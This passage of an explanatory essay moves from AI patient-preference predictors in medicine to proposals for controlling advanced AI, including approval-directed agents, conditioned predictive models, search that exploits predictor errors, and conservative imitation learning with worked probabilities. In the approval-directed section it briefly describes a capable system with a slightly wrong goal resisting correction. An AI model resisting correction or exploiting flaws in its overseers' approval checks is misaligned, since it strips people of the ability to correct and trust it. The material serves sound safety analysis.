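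These tests also measure agreement with answers to hypothetical questions. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that nobody may ever be able to confirm a prediction about an incapacitated patient. Some patients die, and those who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what people said shortly before they lost the ability to decide and, where possible, after they recovered. Predictions by relatives are hard to confirm for the same reasons, so it makes sense to compare the methods with each other instead of demanding certainty from only one.

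### Whether an accurate prediction respects the patient

Some critics would object to a patient preference predictor even if it were more accurate than relatives. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises their concern about the original proposal, which is that a decision about someone's treatment should reflect that person's own values, not what people of the same age, race or income tend to want. The personalised version partly answers this objection because it would learn from what the patient wrote and did.

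The critics Starke and Jox think accurate prediction is not enough. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasons behind the patient's preferences, which requires the kind of knowledge that comes from a relationship with the patient. On this view, a correct prediction that isn't based on reasons the patient would recognise respects the patient no more than a lucky guess would.

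Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather would want treatment helps a family who want to respect his wishes, even if they don't know why. They add that relatives predict patients' choices with only modest accuracy, which gives little sign that they usually know the patient's reasons. A language model could also point to evidence, such as an email in which the patient wrote, after visiting a friend's father who could no longer communicate, that he would never want to live like that. The family could judge the email's importance for themselves, which would be useful even if the email had played no part in the model's prediction, as long as it was real.

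The reply works well for a model that advises relatives, but less well for one that replaces them. If the family decide after reading the email, people who knew the patient still weigh his reasons, which nobody does if the hospital follows the model's output directly. Starke and Jox's objection therefore applies mainly to giving the model the final decision, and they helped to develop the Swiss models despite their views.

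Another way to protect autonomy is to involve patients while they can still decide. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a model could draft a person's instructions for future care for that person to correct and approve. The draft might influence the person's decisions, as any disclosed forecast can, but the approved instructions would be their own choice.

### How accurate is accurate enough for a patient

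Earp and colleagues originally argued that a personalised predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives to be useful. Critics answered that its benefits would also have to outweigh its drawbacks, including the risks to privacy and the work of building and regulating it. Some added that a model used to overrule relatives, or to settle disputes between them, should be clearly better than they are. But for a patient with no relatives, even a model only as accurate as a typical relative could be an improvement.

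A model could also be useful without being better than a relative. Suppose, for illustration, that a relative is right 68% of the time, a model is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree in 57% of cases, and in 83% of those they would both be right. When they disagreed, the model would be right only 52% of the time, so it would be little help in deciding which of them was right, but the doctor would know from the disagreement that the patient's wishes were uncertain. In practice, both may be wrong about patients with unusual views, which would make their agreement less reassuring.

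Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If withholding treatment that the patient wanted is four times as bad as giving treatment that the patient did not want, doctors should treat whenever

4p > 1 − p

where p is the probability that the patient wants the treatment. That means treating whenever p is above 20%. A patient with a 30% chance of wanting treatment should receive it, although a model scored on accuracy would predict a refusal. For this use, the model has to be well calibrated around 20%, and its overall accuracy says little about that. If giving unwanted treatment is just as bad as withholding wanted treatment, the threshold moves to 50%.

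### Doing what a person would approve of

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI systems would have them act on predicted human judgements all the time. In *Approval-directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined an assistant called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

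Christiano proposed this as an alternative to giving a system a goal. A capable system whose goal is slightly wrong has a reason to stop people from correcting it, since the correction would interfere with that goal. Arthur would resist correction only if it predicted that Hugh would approve of the resistance. Christiano also suggested that AI systems could help Hugh judge actions, which would let his judgement improve as Arthur became more capable.

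*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a different plan, in which developers train a network only to predict. A user describes a situation, and the network predicts what someone would observe in it. For example, the user could supply the title page of a report by a careful research team that had spent ten years on a problem, and the network would predict the rest. The user could then use what such a team would have concluded, without waiting for it to do the work.

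Hubinger and colleagues worry that this plan could fail even if the predictions are accurate. If the described report is better than any human team could write, or comes from a future in which AI systems write most research, its most likely author is an AI system. The network would then predict what that system would write, which could be harmful. They suggest describing situations in which human authors are much more likely than AI ones, although this limits how much help a user can ask for.

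### When a search finds the predictor's mistakes

Hugh could check Arthur's predictions by thinking at length about a random sample of actions and comparing his ratings with Arthur's estimates. Suppose he found that only one estimate in a thousand was seriously wrong. That error rate may still be too high for Arthur, although it would be excellent for a survey or a hospital, because Arthur doesn't choose its actions at random. If it has a million options, its estimates are seriously wrong for about 1,000 of them. Some of these may be terrible actions with very high estimated ratings, and a search for the highest rating will find them.

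The risk grows with the number of options Arthur compares. In the worst case, every mistaken estimate is higher than every correct one, so Arthur chooses an option with a mistaken estimate whenever there is one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.999ᵏ, where k is the number of options.

| Options compared | Chance of choosing a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

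To keep the chance of any wrong prediction below 1% across a million options, the predictor could be wrong about no more than one option in 100 million. Confirming such a low error rate would require an enormous random sample.

This worst case depends on errors that are large and unrelated to how good an action is. Small errors on every option do much less harm. Suppose the true ratings and the errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Out of a million options, the one with the highest estimated rating would then be estimated at about 6.9 standard deviations above average, and its true rating would be about half that. Hugh would get a worse action than Arthur predicted, but still an unusually good one. The objection is strongest when a few estimates can be wildly wrong, as may happen when the search reaches plans unlike anything in the training data.

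If Hugh examined the chosen plan before Arthur carried it out, he would catch the mistakes he can recognise, but not a bad plan that Arthur had correctly predicted he would approve. A search for plans that Hugh would approve can find ones he would approve by mistake, as well as ones where Arthur's prediction is wrong.

### Imitating instead of searching

A system can do what a person would probably do instead of searching for the action they would rate highest. If the person would take one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the system takes them at those same rates. Rare prediction errors then lead to bad actions only rarely, because the system isn't searching for actions that it wrongly predicts the person would rate highly. Over a long run of decisions, though, one bad action can lead to a situation the person would never have been in, where the system has few examples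 to learn from.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that starts with a collection of possible models of a person and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities whenever it sees the person act, and keeps the models that remain plausible. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the rest of the time the imitator asks the person to act instead.

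For example, two models might remain plausible for how Hugh would deal with a suspicious email.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Report it | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Open the attachment | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask Hugh | | | 15% |

The imitator never opens the attachment on its own, because one plausible model predicts that Hugh never would. If the correct model of Hugh is among those the imitator keeps, it can't be more likely than Hugh to take any given action on its own. Asking Hugh to act instead adds at most another 15% of his usual probability of taking that action.

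This is why the method can limit the chance of a disaster over a whole run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event sufficiently unlikely with the person acting throughout remains unlikely with the imitator, and that the imitator asks for help less and less often. Suppose the probabilities of asking add up to no more than 3 over a run. Any event is then at most about 20 times (e³) as likely as it would have been with Hugh in charge, so a one-in-a-million disaster would have a chance of at most about one in 50,000. The proof allows the sum of these probabilities to grow slowly with time, so the guarantee weakens in longer runs.

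The guarantee requires that the collection include a model that gives exactly the right probabilities for the person, and that the imitator not discard it. The less prior probability that model has, the more cautious the imitator must be and the more often it may have to ask the person. Nobody knows how to ensure that a neural network trained on human choices meets this condition, and keeping track of every plausible model would take far too much computation. The person also has to be available whenever the imitator asks.

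Even a perfect imitator would be only as careful and capable as the person it imitates. If Hugh would open a dangerous attachment one time in 100, the imitator could do so about as often and still satisfy the theorem. Developers could try to get a better plan by having the imitator produce 1,000 and choosing the one with the highest predicted approval, but that would reintroduce the search. If the predictor is wrong about one plan in 1,000, the chance of choosing a mistake could again be as high as 63%.
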